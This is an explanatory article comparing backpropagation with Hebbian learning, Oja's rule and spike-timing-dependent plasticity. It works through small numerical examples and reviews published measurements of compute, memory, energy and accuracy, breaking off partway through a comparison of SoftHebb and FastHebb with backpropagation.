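# Hebbian and spike-timing-dependent plasticity as replacements for backpropagation: cost, accuracy and use

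## What do backpropagation, Hebbian learning and spike-timing-dependent plasticity each compute?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units called neurons, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. It then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Almost every network in wide use today, including those behind chatbots, learns by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output, passes it backward through every layer, and shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

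Local learning rules use much less information than backpropagation. Under such a rule, a weight changes according to the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron, and the weight itself. Hebbian rules use levels of activity, while spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) uses the timing of brief pulses. Neuroscientists study these rules because they doubt that brains could run backpropagation. Chip designers are interested because a processor that keeps each weight beside its computing unit could apply a local rule without moving much data.

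Whether local learning rules can replace backpropagation depends first on what they compute. A very small network is enough to show how this differs from what backpropagation computes.

### One step of backpropagation

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. The inputs are 1 and 0.5. The first hidden neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.2, so its activity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The second has weights 0.2 and 0.6, so its activity is 0.5. The output neuron has weights 0.5 and 1.0, so it produces 0.5 × 0.7 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.85. All the sums are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. If the correct answer is 0.35, the output is too high by 0.5.

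With half the squared difference as the measure of error, the chain rule gives the gradient for each weight, which is the amount by which the error would grow per unit increase in that weight. For the two output weights, the gradient is the output error times the sending activity, or 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each hidden neuron's share of the error is its weight into the output times the output error, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first and 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the second. Multiplying the first neuron's share by its inputs gives gradients of 0.25 and 0.125 for its two weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, these weights drop by 0.025 and 0.0125. If all six weights are updated this way, the output falls from 0.85 to about 0.74, closer to the target.

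In general, as Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, write it, the gradient for the weight from neuron j to neuron i is δᵢ·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the sender's activity and δᵢ the receiver's error signal. For a hidden neuron

δᵢ = Φ′(zᵢ) · Σₖ Wₖᵢ δₖ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's summed input, Φ′ is the slope of its activation function at zᵢ, and the sum runs over all neurons k that it sends output to.

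Even the toy calculation needed several things that a local rule does not. The update to the first layer used the inputs 1 and 0.5 after the output had been computed, so the network had to store its activations. A deep network must store every layer's activations until the errors reach that layer. The toy calculation also needed a separate backward pass, which carries errors through the network instead of activities.

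The calculation of the hidden neurons' errors used the weights 0.5 and 1.0, which also carried activity forward. In general, the forward pass multiplies by the weight matrix W and the backward pass by its transpose. The backward path therefore needs an exact copy of the forward weights, a requirement called weight transport. Montanari and colleagues note that there is little anatomical evidence for such symmetric connections in the brain. An ordinary processor meets the requirement easily by reading the same memory in a different order, but it is a real obstacle for a device in which each weight sits at one physical connection and signals pass through it one way.

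The last requirement is that the first layer wait to change its weights until the output layer has finished and the error has come back. *NeuroTrain*, a survey of learning rules for spiking networks (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026), calls this update locking, meaning that a weight change has to wait for an operation across the whole network, such as a full backward pass.

Backpropagation's arithmetic is efficient. It computes each neuron's error signal once and reuses it for all of that neuron's incoming weights, so, as Montanari and colleagues point out, computing all the gradients takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass. A local rule relaxes the requirements on where information has to be and when.

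### Hebb's rule, and why it needs a repair

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the idea behind local rules in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), where he speculated about memory. He assumed that if cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, something grows or changes in the cells so that "A's efficiency, as one of the cells firing B, is increased". He guessed that small swellings on the sending fibre get larger, but conceded that he had no direct evidence for this. He also called the general idea of association old. The slogan "neurons that fire together wire together" came from the neurobiologist Carla Shatz, according to *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits*.

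Modellers turned the postulate into a product:

Δw = η · x · y

where x is the sending activity, y the receiving activity and η the learning rate. Apply it to the first hidden neuron from the example, with inputs (1, 0.5), weights (0.6, 0.2), response 0.7 and η = 0.1. The weights rise by (0.07, 0.035).

Backpropagation lowered the same two weights, but the Hebbian rule raised them because both ends of each connection were active and the formula has no term for the target. If both hidden neurons follow the Hebbian rule while the output weights stay fixed, the output rises from 0.85 to about 0.96, further from the correct 0.35. Hebbian learning responds to which inputs tend to be active together. Averaged over many inputs, the change in a neuron's weight vector is η·C·w, where the matrix C holds the average product of every pair of inputs. These correlations can be useful for describing a set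 of images, but whether they help with a given task depends on whether the strong ones matter for the answer.

The rule is also unstable. A larger weight produces a larger response, which produces a larger increase in the weight. If the example neuron receives the same input repeatedly, each showing multiplies its response by 1.125, so after fifty showings the response has grown from 0.7 to about 250. The rule cannot reverse this growth, because every step lengthens the weight vector of a neuron that simply sums its inputs.

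An obvious cure is to rescale the weights after each step so that their squares sum to one. Each connection would then need to know about all the others, and the rule would stop being local. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, found a way round this. The Finnish mathematician took the rescaled rule, expanded it in powers of the learning rate, and threw away every term with the rate squared or higher. What remains is

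Δw = η · y · (x − y·w)

The other weights now affect the update only through the response y, which is already available at each of the neuron's connections. The extra term, −η·y²·w, works like forgetting that gets stronger as the neuron responds more strongly.

For the example neuron, the bracket is (1 − 0.7 × 0.6, 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.2) = (0.58, 0.36), and the weights change by about (0.041, 0.025), compared with (0.07, 0.035) under the plain rule. With the same input repeated, the weights now level off at about (0.89, 0.45), a vector of length one, and the response settles at 1.12. For varied inputs and small learning rates, Montanari and colleagues show that the average squared length of the weight vector grows at a rate proportional to 1 − |w|², so its length moves towards one. The vector ends up pointing along the data's first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

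A layer of such neurons receiving the same inputs would all learn the same thing. Oja observed that models of this kind usually add inhibition between neighbours. The present-day version is winner-take-all competition, often in a soft form where each neuron's update scales with its share in a softmax, which converts the layer's responses into positive fractions that add up to one. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines this with Oja's rule by replacing the leading y with that share. Responses of 0.7 and 0.5 get shares of 0.55 and 0.45, so competition is mild here. With larger differences or a sharper softmax, one neuron does nearly all the learning. Computing the shares requires the responses of the entire layer, but Caviglia and colleagues, like most of the literature, still count rules that use layer-level information as local learning.

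### Spikes and their timing

The neurons so far pass along a number. Neurons in the brain mostly send brief all-or-nothing pulses, or spikes, and a spiking neural network imitates that. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence*, write as

τₘ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

V is the neuron's voltage, I the input current that arriving spikes deliver through the weights, R a resistance and τₘ a time constant. Input pushes the voltage up and a leak pulls it back toward rest. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. If the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest and the time constant is 20 milliseconds, a steady input that would bring the voltage to 20 millivolts above rest makes the neuron fire about every 28 milliseconds. An input that would bring it to only 10 millivolts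 above rest never makes it fire.

Backpropagation can't train spiking neurons directly, because the step from "no spike" to "spike" has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no error passes back. The standard workaround is the surrogate gradient, which keeps true spikes when the network runs but uses a smooth approximation of the slope in the backward pass. The method also has to trace errors back through time, and it usually stores the network's state at every time step. Surrogate-gradient training is the natural baseline for local rules in spiking networks.

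Hebb's wording implied an order of events, since a cell that helps to fire another must act first, but the product x·y leaves that order out. Two studies of rat brain tissue, one from 1997 and one from early 1998, showed that a connection strengthens if the sender's signal arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiver's spike, weakens if it arrives 10 milliseconds after, and does not change if the gap is 100 milliseconds. The effect of delays in between was unclear until Bi and Poo measured it in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons* (1998). They recorded from connected pairs of rat neurons in a dish and paired the two cells' activity 60 times, once a second, at a chosen delay.

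Receiving spikes that came within 20 milliseconds after the input strengthened the connection, on average by 48% across 14 connections. Receiving spikes within 20 milliseconds before the input weakened it, on average by 18% across 12. Outside those 40 milliseconds almost nothing happened. The usual formula for this STDP window has two exponentials, with Δt the time of the receiving spike minus the time of the sending spike:

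Δw = A₊ · exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

With an amplitude of 0.01 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a receiving spike 10 milliseconds after the sending one increases the weight by 0.01 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.006. If the receiving spike comes 10 milliseconds before the sending one instead, the same constants reduce the weight by about 0.006. These values are plausible, since sixty pairings with the receiving spike 5 milliseconds after the sending one would add about 0.47 to a weight of 1, close to the average strengthening that Bi and Poo measured.

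STDP computes whether one neuron's spikes tend to come just before another's. If the two fire independently, positive and negative delays are equally common, so the connection strengthens on average if A₊τ₊ is larger than A₋τ₋ and weakens if it is smaller. Like the product rule, STDP can make weights grow without limit, because a stronger connection makes the receiver more likely to fire right after the sender, which strengthens the connection again. Modellers therefore cap the weights or make the changes smaller as a weight nears its maximum.

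The formula simplifies the biology. Bi and Poo found that results scattered widely in a zone of about 5 milliseconds around simultaneous firing, where the formula has a clean jump. Connections that were already strong did not strengthen further, and connections onto inhibitory neurons did not change. *Phenomenological models of synaptic plasticity based on spike timing* (Morrison, Diesmann and Gerstner, 2008), a review, cites a 2001 experiment in which 60 pairings in the strengthening order had no effect at a low repetition rate but a large one at 20 per second. It also notes that a single pair of spikes has no effect in most experiments, while the formula changes the weight a little at every pair. Engineers mostly use the formula anyway because it is simple.

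Taken literally, it would require a list of every spike time for every neuron. Traces remove the need. A trace is a number that jumps up when a neuron fires and decays exponentially afterward:

dx/dt = −x/τ, plus a jump of A at each spike

Each neuron has one trace as a sender and one as a receiver. When the sending neuron fires, the weight drops by the current value of the receiver's trace. When the receiving neuron fires, the weight rises by the current value of the sender's trace. ANNarchy's *STDP* notebook, a worked example for a neural simulation package, implements this form of the rule with a strengthening time constant of 20 milliseconds. In the example above, the sender's trace jumps to 0.01 and decays to 0.006 by the time the receiver fires 10 milliseconds later, matching the value from the exponential.

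Morrison and colleagues describe two versions of the trace, which produce different weight changes when spikes come close together. Suppose the sender fires at 0 and 10 milliseconds and the receiver at 20. If each spike adds to what is left of the trace, the weight rises by 0.0097, the sum of both pairings. If each spike resets the trace to a fixed value, only the latest sending spike counts, and the weight rises by 0.006. In both versions, a thousand senders fully connected to a thousand receivers have a million weights but need only two thousand traces, which some chips hold in dedicated circuits.

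### Adding a third factor

Hebb's rule, Oja's rule and STDP are all two-factor rules: the change depends on the activity at the two ends of the connection, and sometimes on the weight. A three-factor rule multiplies that local quantity by another signal. Caviglia and colleagues give the general form as

Δw ∝ e · M

where M may be a reward, an error or some projection of the target, and e is an eligibility trace, a decaying record, kept at each connection, of recent joint activity there. The trace bridges the delay between an event and its consequence. If a pair of spikes leaves 0.006 in a trace that decays over one second, a reward half a second later still finds about 0.0037 to act on. A positive M turns this into strengthening and a negative M into weakening. Hua and colleagues point to biological parallels, among them evidence that dopamine can switch plasticity on or reverse its direction.

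In the toy network, a third factor of −1 would have turned Oja's increase of (0.041, 0.025) into a decrease of the same size. Backpropagation also produced a decrease. The source of the −1 is therefore critical. Hua and colleagues take it from the sign of the backpropagated gradient, so their method keeps the backward pass. Caviglia and colleagues use the term "spatially local" more strictly, accepting a rule with a global signal only if the signal does not reintroduce update locking.

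### The standard test sets

Two-factor rules use no labels, so they don't assign neurons to classes. To measure classification accuracy, researchers add a readout, a final classifier that they often train separately with labels. The accuracy reported for Hebbian learning or STDP therefore depends on both the learned features and the readout.

Most such scores come from four image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but in 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. The 2012 version of ImageNet, which researchers use for comparisons, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.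 Random guessing scores 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. For ImageNet, many papers also give top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the best guess.

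## Do local rules save computation, memory or energy on ordinary processors?

On an ordinary processor, dropping the backward pass usually doesn't greatly reduce the resources needed for training, because a local rule still has to run the network forward and update the weights. It can save some memory, waiting and data movement, but on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training neural networks, only part of these savings reduces training time or energy use.

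### Arithmetic

A fully connected network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 units has a million weights per layer. Computation is usually counted in multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication whose result is added to a running sum. The forward pass takes one multiply-add per weight, or a million per layer for each image. Backpropagation uses another million to send the errors back through the layer, and a million more to multiply every error signal by every sending activity to get the gradient. The total is three million per layer for each image, or about 3.8 billion for a batch of 128 images across all ten layers.

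Oja's rule takes about the same amount of computation if every neuron learns from every image in turn. After the forward pass, each weight needs one multiply-add to compute x − y·w and another to scale the result and add it to the weight, so the total is again three million multiply-adds. If the updates are averaged over the batch, the decay term needs only each neuron's average squared response and one multiplication per weight per batch, and the total drops to about two million.

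Some Hebbian rules need more computation than backpropagation. Lagani, Falchi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable bio-inspired training of Deep Neural Networks with FastHebb*, use one called Hebbian principal component analysis, in which each neuron learns from the part of the input that the neurons before it in the layer leave unexplained. Their efficient version takes time proportional to PQM + PQ² + Q²M, for P inputs, Q neurons and M weights per neuron. With 128 inputs and a 1,000-by-1,000 layer, that is nearly ten million multiply-adds per image before counting the forward pass. The last term doesn't grow with P, though, so it becomes minor in a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image and gets hundreds of inputs from each image, one per patch.

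Winner-take-all learning substantially reduces the arithmetic. If only the most active neuron in the layer learns, an image changes 1,000 weights instead of a million. The network still has to compute all 1,000 responses to find the winner, so the total is about one million multiply-adds, a third of backpropagation's. No local rule can use fewer while the forward pass stays dense. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) assigns every neuron to a class and updates only winning neurons from the correct class and the strongest wrong class. In the MNIST version, each layer has 2,560 neurons and 128 winners per class, so one image changes the weights of at most 256 neurons, a tenth of the layer. An image that the network already classifies correctly by a wide enough margin changes no weights.

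### Memory

At four bytes per number, one layer's outputs for 128 images take 0.5 MB, so the activations that backpropagation stores for all ten layers take about 5 MB. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (2026) gives the general formulas. With batch size m and Aⱼ activations per image in layer j, the two methods store

backpropagation: m · (A₀ + A₁ + … + A_L)

one layer ℓ at a time: m · (Aℓ₋₁ + Aℓ)

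The second line is 0.5 MB for the active layer's outputs plus another 0.5 MB for its inputs, regardless of how many layers the network has.

In this network the saving is only 4 MB out of about 165 MB, or less than 3%. The ten million weights take up 40 MB, their gradients another 40 MB, and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each weight a further 80 MB. In convolutional layers, activations take up more memory than weights because the layers apply the same small filters across the whole image. A layer with 128 filters of 3 by 3, reading 128 channels at 32 by 32 positions, has only 0.6 MB of weights but produces 67 MB of activations per batch. Ten such layers need about 670 MB for activations under backpropagation, but 134 MB when trained one at a time. Spiking networks could save even more, because surrogate-gradient training usually also stores the state at every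 time step.

A rule can be local at each connection and still lose this advantage. Loverich's method uses scores that sum activity across all the layers to choose which classes to strengthen and weaken. No layer can learn until the forward pass has finished, so the program stores every layer's inputs and outputs until then, much as backpropagation does.

The small classifiers that many backpropagation-free methods attach to each layer for training can also use a lot of memory. With ten classes, a classifier on a layer with 1,000 units and one million weights adds 10,000 weights, or 1%. In a language model that chooses among 50,000 word pieces, it would add 50 million. *The Price of Locality* (2026) reports peaks of 40 to 44 GB per GPU for its largest language models when each layer had its own output classifier, against 12 to 18 GB for its medium and large models. Part of that increase comes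 from the larger model size.

### Waiting and data movement

If each layer had its own processor, a two-factor local rule would avoid update locking, because the first layer could update its weights immediately and take the next batch while the others worked. A single GPU runs the layers one after another and gives each the whole chip, so little hardware sits idle for a local rule to use.

Data movement matters because fetching a number from a processor's main memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. A local rule avoids moving error signals and reading the weights a second time in transposed order. The saving depends on the hardware, as Ikemoto (2026) explains in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*. To read the transpose, a custom digital chip with ordinary single-port memory needs either a second copy of the weights or a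 different access pattern. A resistive crossbar, a grid of wires that stores a weight at each crossing, works in both directions, so the transpose adds almost no overhead.

A GPU keeps its weights in a memory separate from its computing units. Under any learning rule, the weights have to move to those units for the forward pass, and the changed weights have to move back. *GPU Parallelization Strategies for Forward and Backward Propagation in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) found that memory bandwidth, more than arithmetic, limited its baseline GPU code for training a small network. Cutting the arithmetic in such a program would do little to speed it up. Winner-take-all learning does write back fewer weights, since a batch of 128 images has at most 128 different winners in a layer of 1,000 neurons. But GPUs are most efficient at large dense matrix products, and selecting scattered rows loses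 some of the savings.

### What removing the backward pass saves on a real GPU

The most careful measurements come from Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*. They compared three methods with a tuned backpropagation baseline in almost 1,000 runs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reading the power draw of an Nvidia A100 five times a second. All three methods compute gradients inside each layer or block, and none is Hebbian, so the study shows what removing the network-wide backward pass saves but does not directly test Hebbian updates.

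Forward-Forward, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, shows each layer real and corrupted examples. It adjusts the layer's weights to make the sum of squared activities, called goodness, high for real examples and low for corrupted ones. This requires two forward passes and two gradient computations per training image. By the count above, that is four million multiply-adds per layer, compared with three million for backpropagation, so a saving was unlikely. In Spyra and Dzwinel's runs, Forward-Forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation and was 0.01 to 1.10 percentage points less accurate. Its peak memory was 0.91 to 1.06 times backpropagation's. Cascaded Forward, which trains a separate predictor on each block of a convolutional network, used 3.0 to 7.1 times as much energy as backpropagation.

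Mono-Forward did better. It gives each layer a matrix that maps the layer's activities to class scores, trains the layer on the resulting classification error, freezes it, and moves on to the next. The final layer's matrix serves as the readout. Spyra and Dzwinel compared it with backpropagation in two ways. In the first, Mono-Forward got the same number of passes over the data as backpropagation, rounded up, which on CIFAR-10 meant 52 passes split into four stages of 13. In the second, each method ran until its validation loss stopped improving. All the networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units for the MNIST-style datasets and three of 2,000 for CIFAR.

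| Dataset | Backpropagation accuracy | Mono-Forward, equal passes | Energy against backpropagation | Mono-Forward, run to convergence | Energy against backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.20% | 97.98% | 0.98× | 98.40% | 3.64× |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.41% | 88.92% | 0.96× | 89.42% | 4.03× |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.47% | 61.36% | 0.80× | 66.37% | 3.20× |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.90% | 32.92% | 0.88× | 37.94% | 3.77× |

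For the same number of passes, Mono-Forward used 12.5% to 19.9% less energy than backpropagation on the larger networks. When trained to convergence, it needed 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes, so it used far more energy in total. It was more accurate on the CIFAR datasets, but these networks are weak at classifying photographs. Spyra and Dzwinel's three-block convolutional network reached 85.6% on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation.

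In the CIFAR-10 network, backpropagation takes about 36 million multiply-adds per image. An average Mono-Forward pass takes about 11 million, because it computes gradients for only one layer and doesn't run the layers above it. That is about 70% less arithmetic, but in the equal-pass comparison energy fell by only 20% and running time by under 3%. The GPU was mostly idle, with average utilisation across the four networks of 11.5% under backpropagation and 6.0% under Mono-Forward, and most of the time went on launching small jobs. The energy saving came from lower power draw, 63 watts against 77. Spyra and Dzwinel expect the energy saving to be closer to the arithmetic saving on a smaller or busier chip, since an A100 draws a lot of power even when idle.

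Mono-Forward recomputes the frozen layers at every stage. On the two smaller networks, storing those layers' outputs on the GPU instead raised memory use by 374% and 404% and made training slightly slower.

Mono-Forward's peak memory use was 25% to 28% lower on the larger networks and no lower on the smaller ones. Spyra and Dzwinel attribute the difference to not having to store activations beyond their stage. But the CIFAR-10 saving was 82 MiB (about 86 MB), while that network's inputs and hidden activations take up less than 5 MB for a batch of 128. Most of the saving probably comes from not storing gradients and optimiser state for layers that are not learning at that moment. If so, that part of the saving depends on training one layer at a time, and a local rule that trains all layers together would not provide it.

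Other measurements are just as mixed. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025), an earlier GPU study, found that Forward-Forward consistently used slightly more peak memory than backpropagation, and suggested that the overhead of separate optimisers and of handling two streams of data was the cause. *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026) measured several methods on 112 datasets. Only direct random target projection did less arithmetic than backpropagation. It sends each layer a fixed random projection of the label and updates the layer during the forward pass, and its peak memory was 532 MB, against 574 MB for backpropagation. Direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each layer through fixed random weights, did the same amount of arithmetic as backpropagation and was slower at every sequence length. A third method, NoProp, took 500 seconds, against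 338 for backpropagation. In one comparison in that study, backpropagation used 4.96 kWh and the other method 3.96 kWh, although both did the same amount of arithmetic. Operation counts can therefore overstate or understate the savings from avoiding backpropagation.

### How fast Hebbian code runs

There is less direct evidence on Hebbian rules, in large part because the code was slow for years. The straightforward program computes a separate weight change for each input and then averages them. For a 1,000-by-1,000 layer and a batch of 128, it has to store 128 million numbers, or 512 MB. That is a hundred times what backpropagation stores in activations for the whole example network.

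FastHebb, the method of Lagani and colleagues, avoids building that table. In soft winner-take-all learning, a neuron's weight change is its share of the response times (input − weights), summed over the inputs. This sum has two parts. Summing shares times inputs over the batch is an ordinary matrix product, which GPUs compute very quickly. In the other part, the weights are the same for every input, so the program can add up the shares first and multiply by the weights once. Memory falls from the order of PQM to Q(P + M), or 4.5 MB in the example, and the result is algebraically identical.

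On an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, new Hebbian code cut one pass of Hebbian principal component analysis over CIFAR-10 from 6 minutes 23 seconds to 19 seconds. With VGG-11, a large convolutional network, one pass over ImageNet went from about 454 hours with the old Hebbian code to under 6.5 with the new, about 70 times faster.

Lagani and colleagues include one method that uses backpropagation, a variational autoencoder, which learns without labels by compressing images and reconstructing them. On CIFAR-10 the autoencoder took 14 seconds per pass against 18 or 19 for FastHebb, and on ImageNet just under three hours against more than three and a half. The autoencoder was faster even though it has to train a second, mirror-image network for the reconstruction and the Hebbian rules don't.

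The Hebbian rules needed fewer passes through the training data, though. On ImageNet, both stopped improving after three passes, while the autoencoder took 16. Total training time was about 11 hours for the Hebbian rules and 48 for the autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, soft winner-take-all learning finished in one pass, which took 18 seconds, while Hebbian principal component analysis took 12 passes and barely beat the autoencoder. These times cover only the stage before a final round of supervised backpropagation, and the Hebbian rules and the autoencoder were learning different things. The times therefore don't show that Hebbian learning trains a classifier faster than backpropagation.

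Krutsylo tests a Hebbian update more directly in *The Hebbian Forward-Forward Algorithm*, which keeps Forward-Forward's scheme but replaces the gradient inside each layer with a product of activities, gated by the layer's goodness. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the Hebbian version matched Forward-Forward's accuracy, trained substantially faster and used less GPU memory. Krutsylo also calls it more resource-efficient than backpropagation, though less accurate. Forward-Forward is easy to beat on speed, since it took 4.1 to 7.4 times as long as backpropagation in Spyra and Dzwinel's runs. Still, the result suggests that the local gradient was part of Forward-Forward's overhead.

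Loverich's class networks are among the fastest purely Hebbian systems with published timings. Custom GPU code on an RTX 4090 took about 2 seconds per pass over MNIST for a network with 15 million weights, and 28 seconds per pass over CIFAR-10 for one with 56 million. A full run of 100 passes takes a little over three minutes on MNIST and about 47 minutes on CIFAR-10. Loverich gives no backpropagation time for the same networks, so these figures don't show whether the rule saves anything.

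### Energy estimates and what they assume

The largest claimed savings are calculated estimates. In *Learning While Inferring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train spiking networks for small devices with a second network that runs from the label back towards the input. Each hidden layer learns to match its counterpart in the reverse network, using gradients that stay inside the layer. Like Mono-Forward, this method uses local gradients and no Hebbian rule. Across 25 datasets, Zhang and colleagues estimate that training takes 36% of backpropagation's energy and 72% of its time per step. Average accuracy was 81.12%, against 84.89% for backpropagation on the same forward networks.

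They estimated energy by counting operations and multiplying by the energy per operation in a published model of an older generation of chips, which is 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-add and 0.9 for a plain addition. An arriving spike requires only an addition. They didn't count the operations in backpropagation's backward pass, but assumed they were twice the dense forward workload. On CIFAR-10, this gives 158 million multiply-adds and 58 million additions per image for backpropagation, or 0.78 millijoules. The local method needs 37 million multiply-adds and 78 million additions, or 0.24 millijoules, which is 0.31 times as much.

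That ratio depends on both the learning rule and the energy assigned to each operation. If every operation used the same energy, the ratio would be 0.53. The rest of the saving comes from spikes replacing multiplications with additions, which use less energy, and the count of additions leaves out silent neurons. A GPU running ordinary dense code gets neither benefit because it still does the multiplications, including those by zero.

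The time estimate rests on a similar assumption. The projected 26 milliseconds for one CIFAR-10 training step assumes that the forward and reverse networks run at the same time and that six workers share the rest without delay. On the GPU, the step took 38 milliseconds with backpropagation, while the four phases of the local method add up to 100 milliseconds when run in sequence. The local gradients took 71 of those milliseconds, although the method has less than a quarter of backpropagation's multiply-adds. Run in sequence, the local method was slower on 24 of the 25 datasets. It would also use more energy on such a GPU unless its average power fell by more than 60%. Zhang and colleagues call the figures estimates and say they have not yet run the models on edge devices.

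The method also limits how far a small device can shrink its batches to save memory, because each layer learns partly by contrasting the images in a batch. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.5% at a batch size of 64 to 36.1% at a batch size of four.

Ikemoto also counts operations, but draws a much more modest conclusion. The neurons fire only when random noise pushes them across a threshold, and each input runs through the network 64 times with different noise. The learning rule estimates the weights from how fluctuations in one layer correlate with those in the next, so errors can travel back without reading the real weights in transposed order. For two hidden layers of 64 units, one update on 128 inputs takes 1.06 million full multiply-adds, against 34.6 million for backpropagation through the same noisy network. Extra memory falls from about a million numbers to 17,000.

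The forward rule loses most of its advantage when compared with backpropagation in an ordinary network of the same size, with no noise and a single run per input. The ordinary network needs 1.61 million multiply-adds and extra memory for 29,000 numbers. The noisy network needs less of both but also performs 104 million simple additions, which the ordinary network doesn't. Using Zhang and colleagues' figures for energy per operation, the forward rule would take about 13 times as much energy as backpropagation, although more efficient integer adders would narrow the gap. Ikemoto describes the result as "a different trade-off rather than a demonstrated saving".

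## How accurate are deep networks trained by Hebbian rules alone?

On handwritten digits, the best networks trained by Hebbian rules come within a percentage point of backpropagation. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10 they reach about 80%, while backpropagation on the same network reaches 84% to 87%. On ImageNet they reach only 26%, while backpropagation reaches 59%. Most of these scores come from hybrid systems, in which Hebbian rules train every layer before the readout and gradient descent trains the readout.

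### How SoftHebb trains a stack of layers

Researchers who train deep networks with Hebbian rules usually compare them with SoftHebb. *SoftHebb* (2021) introduced the rule for shallow networks, and *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) extended it to stacks of convolutional layers. The 2022 paper's CIFAR-10 network has three such layers, with 96, 384 and 1,536 filters. Each filter acts as one neuron, and in the first layer it learns from about a thousand patches of each image.

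The update is the combination of Oja's rule and soft winner-take-all competition described earlier. For each patch, a filter's weights change by

Δw = η · y · (x − u·w)

where x holds the patch's inputs, u is the filter's weighted sum and y is its softmax share. A filter that matches the patch well gets a large share and moves its weights towards the patch.

Journé and colleagues then reverse the sign of the weight change for every filter except the most active one. This anti-Hebbian step moves the other filters' weights away from the patch. In the toy network from earlier, the input (1, 0.5) gives the two hidden neurons responses of 0.7 and 0.5, and shares of 0.55 and 0.45. At a learning rate of 0.1, the more active neuron's weights rise by (0.032, 0.020). The other neuron's weights fall by (0.041, 0.009), the same amount they would have risen without the reversal. If the same input comes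 again, the responses are 0.74 and 0.45, so the difference between them has grown from 0.2 to 0.29. Without the reversal, it would have stayed at about 0.2.

Each neuron has its own learning rate, η·(r − 1)^q, where r is the length of the neuron's weight vector and q is 0.5 in the CIFAR-10 network. A neuron with a weight vector of length 5 learns at a rate of 2η, and one with length 1.01 at 0.1η. The weight vectors start out long and shrink towards length one, so neurons learn quickly at first and slow down as they settle. With this scheme, one pass over the training images is enough, which on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 updates on ten images each.

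Each layer uses the filters' shares for learning but sends different values to the next layer. An activation function called Triangle takes the filters' weighted sums at one position in the image, subtracts their average from each, and sets negative results to zero. For example, sums of 3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 have an average of 1, so the first becomes 2 and the others become 0. The network then raises these values to a power that Journé and colleagues tuned for each layer.

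Pooling then merges neighbouring positions, which halves the height and width of the layer's output. This leaves a quarter of the positions, so the next layer has four times as many filters and the number of activities stays at 24,576. Each layer finishes learning and freezes before the next one starts, although training all of them at once gives very similar accuracy.

The last step is the readout, a single linear layer that maps the final 24,576 activities to ten class scores. Gradient descent trains it with labels for 50 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images. The readout holds about 246,000 of the network's 5.9 million weights, or 4%.

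### SoftHebb and FastHebb against backpropagation

Journé and colleagues reported accuracies of 99.4% on MNIST, 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and 27.3% on ImageNet with Hebbian training. The next best alternative to backpropagation that they listed for CIFAR-10 reached 79.9%. When they trained the same networks by backpropagation, accuracy was 99.45% on MNIST and 84.0% on CIFAR-10, so Hebbian training came within 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and was 3.7 points behind on CIFAR-10.

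SoftHebb was more accurate than backpropagation on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes with 100,000 unlabelled images but very few labelled ones. It scored 76.2%, against 74.5% for backpropagation, which could learn only from the labelled images. When Journé and colleagues used the SoftHebb weights as a starting point for backpropagation, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

For ImageNet, five SoftHebb layers were trained on a random tenth of the images, shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels. Backpropagation was not run on the full dataset because it would have needed too much computing power. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset, SoftHebb scored 81.0% and backpropagation 85.3%.

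Hua and colleagues have since made the missing comparison. They tested SoftHebb on its own kind of network and the two FastHebb rules on the network that goes with them, which has four convolutional layers of 96 to 256 filters and a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons. The numbers in brackets in the table are matched gaps in percentage points.

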